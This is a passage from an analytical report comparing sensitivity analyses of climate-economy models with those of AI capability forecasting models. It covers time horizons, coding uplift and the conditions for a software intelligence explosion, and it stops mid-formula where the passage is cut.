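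Marangoni and colleagues repeated all 23 runs with a global carbon price that starts at $11 a ton in 2020 and rises by 5% a year. The same two drivers had the largest effects, but the median effect of fossil fuel supply fell from 17% to zero in the late SSP3 comparison. How much a lower-ranked driver matters can therefore depend heavily on a policy that the modeler holds fixed.

The ranking also depends on how much the scenario writers varied each driver. Population projections differ little before 2050, so population was unlikely to rank high in that period. When Marangoni and colleagues divided each effect by the size of the change in the driver, fossil fuel supply and low-carbon technology gained importance. Swapping drivers between scenarios also produces inconsistent combinations of assumptions, which scenarios are meant to avoid. Marangoni and colleagues accept this because they think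 such runs may reveal surprises and risks worth preparing for.

### Following a driver through the century

A total over 40 years can't show when a driver starts to matter. In *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses*, Fontana, Tavoni and Vantini (2020) analyzed the whole emissions curve from the same runs. They used the five models with results up to 2090. Each model reports emissions once a decade, so they fitted a smooth curve through the points. They then calculated the individual, total and interaction effects at every moment from 2020 to 2090, so each effect is a curve over time instead of a single number.

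To see which effects stand out from the disagreement between models, they also treated the five models as repeated measurements of one process and tested, for each year, whether a driver's average effect differs from zero. Testing many years would normally produce false alarms, but their procedure limits that risk to 5% for any stretch of years in which the driver has no effect.

In the move to SSP1, only energy intensity and income were significant, both throughout the period. The effect of energy intensity grew almost linearly, while the effect of income grew at a slowing rate and weakened after 2070. Fossil fuel supply was significant only in the move to SSP3. Only one interaction, involving income, was significant, and only in 2059.

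That last result can be true even if Marangoni and colleagues are right to call interactions important determinants of the total effects. Interactions are large in individual models, but their size and sometimes their direction differ between models, so the average is hard to distinguish from zero. In the WITCH model, fossil fuel supply has a total effect of about zero only because its individual and interaction effects cancel.

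The significance levels deserve some caution because the test assumes that the models' errors are independent. All five teams used the same scenarios, and three of them had helped quantify those scenarios. A significant result means that these models agree about a driver, but they could all be wrong about it.

### Sobol indices for a century of emissions

Swapping scenarios compares only a few points. Calculating each driver's share of the variance requires probability distributions for the inputs, and one way to get them is from historical data. In *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements*, Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2021) built a simple model, similar to DICE, that links world population, the world economy and four technologies that replace one another: pre-industrial production, a coal-like fuel, an oil-and-gas-like fuel, and zero-carbon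 energy. They started with a broad distribution for each of 17 inputs and used Bayesian calibration to give more weight to values that reproduce past population, output and emissions. They also used two surveys of experts about future growth and emissions.

The outcome was total emissions from 2018 to 2100 under existing climate policies. The calculation used the design with second-order indices, which comes to 3.6 million runs for 17 inputs. These are the main results:

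| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly output responds to labor | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Growth rate of productivity | not significant | 0.76 |
| Depreciation of capital | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Carbon intensity of the oil-and-gas-like fuel | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Year when zero-carbon energy has half the market | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Maximum population | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Productivity growth has the second-highest total-order index, although its first-order index is too small to report. Economic growth affects emissions less directly than technology does, because its effect depends on other inputs that determine which fuels the economy burns. Srikrishnan and colleagues write that the year zero-carbon energy reaches half the market is the most important input by itself, but in their table the carbon intensity of the oil-and-gas-like fuel has a first-order index twice as large.

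A more serious problem is that some pairwise indices are too large. An input's pairwise indices can't add up to more than its total-order index, which includes them. Productivity growth has pairwise indices of 0.53 with the labor input and 0.34 with the starting level of productivity. These add up to 0.87, but its total-order index is 0.76, so the figures can't all be correct shares of one variance. The 95% intervals are only about 0.01 wide and don't reveal the inconsistency. The broader conclusion doesn't depend on the pairwise indices, because the first-order indices in the table add up to only about 0.6, which leaves much of the variance to interactions.

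Srikrishnan and colleagues think population probably ranks low because the model makes it level off near a maximum. The ranking leaves out the amount of fossil fuel in the ground because nobody has a defensible distribution for it. Instead, the researchers ran the model separately with limits of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 billion tons of carbon. In this model, the limit has little influence on the likely range of emissions, which was about 700 to 1,800 billion tons with the two higher limits and 700 to 1,700 with the lowest.

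### A planner who responds

In those runs, nobody adopts new policies in response to climate change. Arandjelović, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Solving stochastic climate-economy models*, studied a version of DICE in which a planner sees every five years how the economy and the climate have developed, then chooses the emission cuts that give the highest expected welfare. Finding the best choice for every possible situation takes a lot of computation, so they approximated the value of each situation with neural networks. This took up to 18 hours on a 64-core machine, after which they could generate hundreds of thousands of possible futures with little further computation.

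They varied five inputs: productivity growth, the decline in carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output), climate sensitivity, the damage done by a given amount of warming, and the amount of carbon that the upper oceans and living things hold. The first-order indices, in percent, differ greatly between outcomes:

| Outcome | Productivity | Carbon intensity | Climate sensitivity | Damage | Carbon cycle |
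|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 55 | 3 |
| Temperature, 2100 | 1 | 0 | 62 | 13 | 21 |
| Carbon in the air, 2100 | 2 | 1 | 31 | 36 | 26 |
| Economic output, 2100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emissions, 2100 | 4 | 0 | 40 | 44 | 2 |
| Climate damage, 2100 | 1 | 0 | 37 | 46 | 14 |

In this model, the ranking of drivers depends on which outcome is being forecast. Productivity accounts for essentially all the uncertainty about economic output but almost none of the uncertainty about temperature.

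The emissions result looks odd compared with the earlier studies, in which economic growth ranked near the top. Two features of the design probably explain most of the difference. The first is that the planner cuts emissions more when warming is more severe or more costly, so emissions depend mainly on the inputs that determine how much harm they do.

The second is how long a shock lasts. In this model, productivity growth gets a new random draw every five years, so good and bad periods partly cancel, and output in 2100 has a standard deviation of only 24% of its mean. If growth were permanently higher by 1.1 percentage points a year, roughly one standard deviation in a survey of economists, income after 90 years would be about 2.7 times as high. Uncertainty about growth in any single period may look similar in both cases, but it contributes much less to the forecast when the draws are independent.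 Arandjelović and colleagues conclude that modelers could leave out uncertainty in carbon intensity without losing accuracy. Carbon intensity also gets new draws in their model, so their advice may not apply to a model in which a slow decline in carbon intensity persists.

The indices also change with the date. For the social cost of carbon, the share of variance due to productivity rises from zero in 2020 to around 25% in 2150, as many small shocks accumulate. For emissions, productivity's share peaks around 2035 and then falls quickly. The sum of the first-order indices for emissions drops from above 95% in 2020 to just under 40% in 2150, so interactions between drivers account for most of the variance by then. A ranking made for the next few years may therefore not hold over the next century.

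### Uncertainty within and between models

Every result so far except the scenario swaps depends on one model. The largest comparison of the two kinds of uncertainty comes from Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*. They asked whether a forecast varies more because of the numbers that go into a model or because of the choice of model. The variance of all the results together splits into two parts:

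V(Y) = average variance within a model + variance of the models' averages

The first part comes from the drivers and the second from structural uncertainty, to the extent that the participating models represent it.

The six models were DICE, FUND, GCAM, MERGE, IGSM and WITCH. Some are far too slow to run on thousands of random draws, so Gillingham and colleagues split the work into two tracks. In one, each team ran its model 125 times, on a grid with five values for each of three drivers, and the researchers fitted a quadratic emulator to each model's results. In the other, they worked out a probability distribution for each driver. They then drew values from these distributions and ran them through the emulators.

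The study's three drivers were population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity. For population growth, the researchers derived a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points a year from the projections of a research group in Austria. For climate sensitivity, they used a published distribution that combines several lines of evidence. They found no suitable published estimate for productivity growth, so they sent a survey to 25 experts on economic growth. Thirteen experts returned complete answers for the period to 2100, and their combined answers gave a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year.

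In most cases, productivity growth had much more influence than either of the other two drivers. Much of this difference comes from the widths of the input distributions. Total output is population times output per person, so an extra percentage point of growth in either one raises total output by the same proportion. But the standard deviation for productivity growth is about five times that for population growth, so its variance is about 26 times as large.

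The other main finding was that uncertainty about the three drivers appeared to matter more than the differences between the six models. If so, studies that run many models, each with a single set of inputs, miss most of the uncertainty. But the study omitted two drivers, which limits how far this conclusion applies. Gillingham and colleagues wanted to include uncertainty about technology but couldn't find a measure that fitted every model. They also left out climate damage because half the models don't contain it, yet damage accounts for more than half the variance of the social cost of carbon in the study by Arandjelović and colleagues.

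The models also represent technical change in very different ways. To make them comparable, each team adjusted its own model until income per person grew faster or slower by the agreed amount. This was sensible, but it kept disagreement about what causes growth from adding to the differences between models. The six teams were also volunteers from one research community, with models that could accommodate the three drivers. A model built on a different theory of growth might have increased the second part of the variance considerably.

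### Searching for the bad cases

Planners sometimes want to know only what would make a plan fail, not each input's share of the variance. In 2010 Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described a method for this called scenario discovery, a form of factor mapping. The analyst runs a model thousands of times over wide ranges of every input and marks the runs with a bad outcome. An algorithm then searches for a "box", a set of limits on a few inputs, that contains many of the bad runs and few of the others. The usual algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of bad runs among those that remain.

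Coverage is the share of all bad runs that fall inside a box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are bad. In the example, suppose each driver is equally likely to take any value in its range, and a wait of more than nine years counts as bad. About 11% of all runs are then bad. Two conditions, a gap above 6 and software growth below 0.3, define a box with 70% coverage and 61% density. Adding the condition that compute growth is below 0.5 raises the density to 83% but lowers the coverage to 47%. The analyst and the planner have to decide together which box is more useful.

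The box is itself a scenario, derived from the model runs instead of a writer's idea of a coherent future. The analyst first finds the conditions under which the plan fails, and only then do people have to judge whether those conditions are plausible. That is easier than agreeing on a distribution for every input at the start. Density depends on how the analyst sampled the inputs, so a density of 61% doesn't mean a 61% chance of failure.

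A box with straight sides also fits some problems badly. In the example, a wait is long when the gap is large compared with the sum of the two growth rates. The boundary of that region is slanted, so any box must include some harmless cases or miss some bad ones. The analyst can reduce the problem by searching over total growth, c + s, instead of the two rates separately, but must first notice that the rates matter only through their sum.

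### What AI forecasters can borrow

Scenario swapping is the easiest method to apply to AI forecasts. Two forecasters whose dates differ by ten years can treat their assumptions as scenarios A and B. With five drivers, 12 runs show which disagreements account for the difference, and neither forecaster has to state any probabilities. Scenario discovery should also work well, since many AI forecasting models are small enough to run thousands of times in minutes. There is also good reason to state the outcome, the year and the assumed policy with any ranking, because changing any one of these changed the order of the drivers in the climate studies.

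AI forecasters would find the historical record much harder to replace. Srikrishnan and colleagues had figures for population, output and emissions going back to 1820, so they could check their calibration by withholding 39 years of data at random, fitting the model to the rest and repeating this fifty times. This is a generous test, because filling in missing years is easier than predicting the next 39. Developers have trained neural networks at large scale for little more than a decade, so an AI forecaster who withheld a similar share of the record would be testing the model on two or three years.

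Climate economists also rely on judgment for some drivers, even when they have a long record. Gillingham and colleagues used a survey to estimate the uncertainty in productivity growth, partly because the forces behind it change over time, which makes past growth a doubtful guide. Productivity growth was the leading driver in their study, so the uncertainty range for that driver came from the judgment of 13 people. AI forecasters have to rely on judgment for more of their drivers. Evidence on climate sensitivity comes from temperature records, ice ages and volcanic eruptions, but nobody has comparable evidence on how capable a system must be to automate a job that no system has yet automated.

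AI forecasting also has fewer independent models. Climate economists twice brought together six established models, several of which had been compared with one another for years, and had a common set of scenarios to run. AI forecasters have only a handful of full quantitative models, which often take their estimates of compute and software growth from the same few sources. With two or three models, forecasters can barely measure the variance between them, and the models may agree on a top driver only because they share inputs.

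## Which drivers dominate forecasts of when AI reaches a given capability?

Most models that forecast when AI will reach some capability have the same structure as the example T = G / (c + s). They differ most in how they estimate the effective compute that the capability requires, and much of their uncertainty comes from this estimate.

### Requirements based on brains and text

The oldest approach uses the human brain to estimate how much compute AI needs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's operations per second to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything a person can, by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the brain, and added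 a forecast of software progress. Her median date for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050.

Cotra estimated the training compute in several ways. The lowest estimate was based on the computation a brain does while growing up, which is about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The highest was based on the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave these extremes little weight in the forecast, but they are 17 factors of ten apart, a gap that would take 19 years to cross at the example's middle growth rate of 0.9 factors of ten a year.

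The Direct Approach, published in 2023 by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the training compute required from language models' prediction error instead of from the brain. It relies on scaling laws, which describe how this error falls as training compute grows. Some error always remains because human writing is partly unpredictable. The error above this minimum determines how much text a perfect judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. If that length is greater than a scientific paper, the model could presumably do the work of writing one. This gives an upper limit on the compute required, since a system might do good research without imitating researchers so closely.

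The forecast depends heavily on how long a text the model must write while passing for a person. The length a judge needs to tell the model's text from a person's is inversely proportional to the amount by which the model's prediction error exceeds its minimum possible value. If that excess falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.15, which is close to published scaling laws, imitating a person for ten times as long takes almost 5 million times as much compute.

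Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) also starts from a compute requirement, but in this model AI speeds up its own development before meeting that requirement. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, is about the time between two milestones. At the first, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and at the second it could automate all of them. The model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, and effective compute grows faster.

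If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between the two milestones makes AGI arrive earlier. AI reaches the 20% milestone at a lower level of effective compute, so it starts helping with research sooner.

With Davidson's preferred inputs, the model gave 2040 for AGI, and a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 draws gave a median of about 2043. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the model's website, also presents a simulation with a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate all tasks. No other input has its own simulation, which suggests that Epoch considered this one especially important. The website also includes a parameter importance analysis, but Epoch calls it "superficial", so it is weak evidence of how the other inputs rank. Compute and software have since grown faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the model's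 median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### From time horizons to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model bases its requirement on the measured performance of existing AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published it in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Copies of this AI running on 5% of the company's compute would have to get as much coding done as all its human coders working without AI.

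The calculation begins with time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR plots each system's horizon against its release date, but the forecasters need to know how the horizon depends on effective compute. They therefore estimate how effective compute would have grown over the same years without help from AI, and replace each date with an amount of effective compute. They extend the trend until the horizon is as long as they think an Automated Coder needs, and take the effective compute at that point as the requirement.

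The rest of the model calculates when effective compute will reach the requirement. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, fitted to reach 100% at that point. As AI does more of the coding, the company can run experiments faster and its software improves more quickly. The company's supply of compute for experiments and the increasing difficulty of finding improvements both limit this gain. In most of the simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress toward AGI.

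Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed the model with its developers and wrote a summary that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes among its comments. He listed three inputs to which the Automated Coder date is very sensitive:

- how much horizon growth speeds up as horizons get longer
- how long the horizon currently takes to double
- how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs

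All three concern how to interpret a single benchmark. The inputs that describe research, such as how good AI is at choosing experiments, mostly matter after coding is automated.

### Does each doubling get easier?

The first input on Kwa's list is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", called d here. It compares each doubling of the time horizon with the one before. At d = 0.9, each doubling takes 90% as much growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) as the previous one, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially, or "superexponentially". At d = 1 the growth is exponential, and above 1 it is slower than that. If effective compute grows steadily and the next doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

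D · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months

or simply n · D months when d is 1. Starting from a horizon of one hour, 12 doublings lead to about two years of full-time work, and 18 lead to about 130 years. Lifland's median for D in December 2025 was 5.5 months, which gives these waits:

| Difficulty factor d | Years to a 2-year horizon | Years to a 130-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
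| 1.00 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| 1.05 | 7.3 | 12.9 |

The full model also allows for changes in compute growth and for help from AI, but the table shows why d is so influential. The effect of the required horizon also depends strongly on d. At d = 0.9, a 130-year requirement adds only about seven months to the wait, because the horizon would become infinite after 55 months anyway. At d = 1.05, it adds more than five years. A sensitivity test that varies the required horizon while holding d at a low value will therefore make the requirement look unimportant.

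One of the developers got a similar result while trying to move the Automated Coder date to 2040 on the model's website. Raising d alone to 0.99 moved the date to January 2040, and raising the present doubling time alone to 9.5 months moved it to December 2039. Raising the required horizon to its maximum was not enough, and even with d also raised to 0.95, the date was July 2038.

Forecasters report quite different dates for the same change in d. In METR's February 2026 note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa writes that d could move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. Elsewhere he ties the 2049 date to d = 1, which gives an exponential trend. A reader on an online forum who set d to 1 got 2042. Kokotajlo, also using an exponential trend, got 2034, five years later than with his usual value.

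These figures can all be correct, because they come from different values of the other inputs. Lifland thought an Automated Coder might need a horizon of about 125 years, while Kokotajlo's estimate was 3 years. Those are 5.4 doublings apart, or two and a half years at 5.5 months per doubling. The difference grows if compute growth slows, as it eventually does in the model, because the last doublings then take longest. The present doubling time also matters: Kokotajlo's date for an exponential trend falls from 2034 to 2030 if the horizon doubles every four months. The result of a single run may also differ from the median of many random ones. The website also accepts values of d above 1, which can push the date past 2049 by any amount.

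The main argument for a value below 1 is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. An exponentially growing horizon is always finite, so it would never reach that point. Kokotajlo concedes that the horizon might instead follow an ordinary exponential trend and then jump.

One commenter objected that this argument is about the measuring scale and doesn't show that the capabilities needed for an Automated Coder will arrive any sooner. Suppose forecasters expected systems to reach a certain horizon at a high level of effective compute, and thought that same level was right for automating coding. If the horizon grows superexponentially, systems will reach it with less effective compute. Whether automating coding also takes less depends on how closely the two are linked. A developer replied that a very long horizon is itself direct evidence that a system can automate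 coding. That justifies using horizons as evidence, but it doesn't explain what a horizon of several years would mean. Kwa points out that such long tasks involve feedback from managers and other details that the definition of a time horizon doesn't specify.

The data don't settle the value of d either. METR's trend has been steeper since 2024, as one would expect if d were below 1. But Kokotajlo notes that progress on other benchmarks sped up too, including some where nobody expects superexponential growth. He suspects this happened because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute.

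### What changed in 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements from METR had led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

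Starting from a one-hour horizon with d at 0.9, the formula above implies that the shorter doubling time brings Kokotajlo's date forward by roughly 11 months, and the lower requirement then brings it forward by roughly two more. The doubling time, which METR can measure, had a much larger effect than the requirement, which Kokotajlo had to judge for himself, but only because d was low enough to make the requirement unimportant.

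By August the AI Futures Project had decided to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and people disagree strongly about d. It added two other ways to estimate the requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The other, which the project prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

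They also published a simple version of the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U₀ is the present uplift, U₁ the uplift at which coding is fully automated, and D the doubling time, the wait is

T = D · log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. This requires 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one input at a time to another value that the forecasters discuss gives:

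| Input changed | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 |
| Present uplift 4, from a survey of Anthropic employees | 13 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated Coder uplift 32, the full model's median | 25 |

Here, doubling the requirement from 20 to 40 would add only about five months. The present uplift matters most because the forecasters know so little about it, and its low values affect the forecast more than its high ones.

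The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually strong model. But the 1.25 was a median among employees selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from comparing different statistics. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, although a constant exaggeration would distort the growth rate less than the level.

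All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. In the full model, all three methods use the same projections of compute and labor, so an error there would shift all three dates.

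The August forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible, so any ranking of drivers based on them omits regulation and voluntary slowdowns.

### A model with eight inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. Kwa's February note for METR describes a simpler model with eight, which doesn't use time horizons at all. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development, using two equations:

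S′ = [L / (1 − f)]^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v · [ln(C · S) − ln E])

S is software efficiency, and S′ is how fast it increases. L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ determine how much research benefits from more labor and more compute, and β determines how much harder improvement becomes as software gets better. In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly further growth in effective compute automates the rest.

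Kwa assumes that people work only on tasks that AI can't do, and that AI is fast enough never to hold up the rest. If AI automates 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, so effective labor is L / (1 − f). He describes his inputs as educated guesses:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Fraction of tasks automated in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
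| Diminishing returns to software research, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labor's share, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Software growth in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Human labor | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

In the model Kwa tested, the median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa set one input at a time to a series of values, drew the others at random, and recorded the median date for each value. High values of β and 1/v delay automation the most, while the other inputs have modest effects.

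The slowness of automation has a large effect because it sets the gap that effective compute has to cross. Going from 50% to 99% automation means raising ln(C · S) by 4.6/v. Effective compute has to grow about 1,000-fold (three orders of magnitude) when 1/v is 1.5, and about 240 million-fold (more than eight) when 1/v is 4.2. This input therefore plays much the same role as G in the example.

Diminishing returns determine how fast software can cross that gap. Dividing the first equation by S shows that software's growth rate equals research effort divided by S^β. Once software is 1,000 times as efficient, keeping its growth rate constant takes 8 times the original research effort if β is 0.3, but 1,000 times if β is 1. Still, setting β to 0.9 alone delays the median only to 2034. Kwa finds that a date after 2036 requires both strong diminishing returns and slow automation, unless 1/v is above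 3.6.

Labor's share matters less, even though automation raises labor and not compute. Both inputs grow very quickly in this model, so shifting weight from compute to labor has little net effect on research effort. In a run that reaches 99% automation in 2032, effective labor grows roughly 600-fold and compute roughly 200-fold. With α + ζ at 0.9, research effort then rises about 130-fold if labor's share is 0.12 and about 170-fold if it is 0.35.

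That result depends on the assumed growth of compute. Labor's share would matter a great deal if compute stopped growing while effective labor still rose 600-fold. Research effort would then double with a labor share of 0.12 but rise 7.5-fold with a share of 0.35.

Kwa's test does not vary compute growth, which follows a single path in the table, or current software growth, which he fixes at 5-fold a year. He names two key uncertainties, the measurement of software progress and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks, but his test covers only the second.

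Kwa made several assumptions that tend to delay automation, such as that AI never automates every task and that its capabilities don't grow superexponentially. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. He also says that he can't check his model against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. His prediction therefore rests on guesses, which seem too weak to support a claim about every reasonable model.

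### Can measured uplift narrow the range?

Kwa argued that rough estimates of uplift would give much tighter forecasts than time horizons would. Lifland doubted this and thought Kwa's model was "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output.

Kwa defended the case for uplift with a calculation. In his model, AI multiplies labor by 1 / (1 − f), where f is the share of tasks automated, so an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 means that AI had automated 37.5% of tasks. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, automation is moving along its S-shaped curve fast enough to reach 95% in about four years if the pace holds. Because effective compute may grow more slowly, Kwa claimed only that the date should fall before about 2045, which would still make the 2049 date from an exponential horizon trend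 unlikely.

Lifland replied that there is very little evidence about present uplift or the shape of the curve. Kwa had taken the 1.6 from the AI Futures Model's website, but Lifland said it was out of date and should have been 1.8. In the same calculation, that change of 0.2 in a poorly measured number shortens the time to 95% automation by almost a third, from four years to 2.7. After talking, both agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026.

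In July, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate uplift from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, then in a standard economic model the researcher's total output is 8^0.5, or 2.8, times its former level. The estimate stays within about 3% of 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding can replace other research work, because the eightfold increase already reflects how researchers have rearranged their time.

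Other assumptions matter much more. Kwa assumed that 50% of time was once spent on coding, but acknowledged substantial uncertainty about that share. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In a small METR trial, the increase in length ranged from 1.2-fold to 2.6-fold. Correcting for a middle value, and assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code, lowers the uplift estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5.

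These figures describe a researcher's total output, while the AI Futures Project's formula uses the speedup in coding alone. The same data leave that speedup much less certain, because the range of assumptions that moves total uplift by only 3% puts the implied speedup per hour of coding anywhere from 4.8-fold to 23-fold. With 4.8 as the present uplift, the formula would put an Automated Coder about a year away, while 23 is already above the level for one. Kwa counts lines of code and the forecasters mean useful coding work, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Companies and forecasters would have to agree on what uplift means before any measurement could settle the date.

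The evidence so far supports Lifland's doubt about how well anyone can measure uplift. Kwa still has a point about uplift's effect on the forecast, because disagreements over present uplift move the date by months or a few years, while d alone can move it by two decades. Uplift's smaller effect depends on uplift minus 1 continuing to double at a roughly steady rate. Kokotajlo has said he would like a high-quality uplift study every six months for several years, which would be enough to test whether it does.

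## Which drivers decide whether AI research speeds itself up?

Forecasters ask whether progress would keep accelerating through better software alone, with no additional chips or researchers, once AI can do most AI research. They call this a software intelligence explosion. Because the answer is yes or no, a sensitivity analysis works differently here.

The usual approach starts from the economist Charles Jones's model of research, which has the same form as Kwa's equation for software:

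A′ = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, A′ is how fast A increases, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. As in Kwa's equation, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same compute can run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort R grows in proportion to software efficiency A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β. Forecasters write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort". Each gain in software must increase research effort by more than is needed to keep progress at the same pace.

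For example, suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.2. After software efficiency doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 1.78 times as much effort, but the supply of effort has doubled, so each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before. If r is 0.8 instead, keeping the same growth rate takes 2.4 times as much effort, so each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before.

Researchers estimate r by dividing past growth in software efficiency by growth in research effort. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

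### Variance when the answer is yes or no

An analyst can score the outcome as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the probability of yes is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. Learning a driver's exact value changes p and therefore the variance. The driver's first-order index is still the share of the variance that learning its value removes on average.

In the example T = G / (c + s), suppose the question is whether the capability arrives within 12 years. It does in seven of the eight cases, so the probability p is 0.875 and the variance is 0.109. If the gap G is 4, the answer is certainly yes. If G is 8, p falls to 0.75 and the variance is 0.188. The average remaining variance is 0.094, so learning the gap removes only 14% of the uncertainty, compared with 59% when the outcome was the date. Learning either software growth or compute growth also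 removes 14%, because the answer is no only when all three drivers have their worst values. With a deadline of 14 years, p is 1 and there is no variance to attribute to any driver, even though the gap still changes the date by several years.

Rare outcomes tend to produce low first-order indices. If an event has a 2% chance, a driver with two equally likely values can at most move that chance to 0% or 4%, so learning the driver's value removes, on average, about 2% of the variance. Because the index measures only a share of the forecaster's uncertainty, it can be low even though someone preparing for a disaster may care a great deal whether the chance is 4% or zero.

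### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Sobol indices to find which inputs decide whether a software explosion happens. Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable, so enough first-year students could outdo a brilliant scientist. The alternative model divides research into many tasks that can only partly replace one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute.

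An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. Unless efficiency improves, a fixed supply of compute is spread more thinly as AI takes on more tasks. The tasks left to people also slow the rest until AI becomes capable of doing them. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, even unlimited compute raises research effort at most about 370-fold under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily tasks can replace one another. The limit is only tenfold if they can't replace one another at all, as in Kwa's model.

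Tadepalli expresses the two requirements as ratios, and both must be greater than 1:

efficiency return = E / g

capability return = k · w · H / [(1 − σ) · g]

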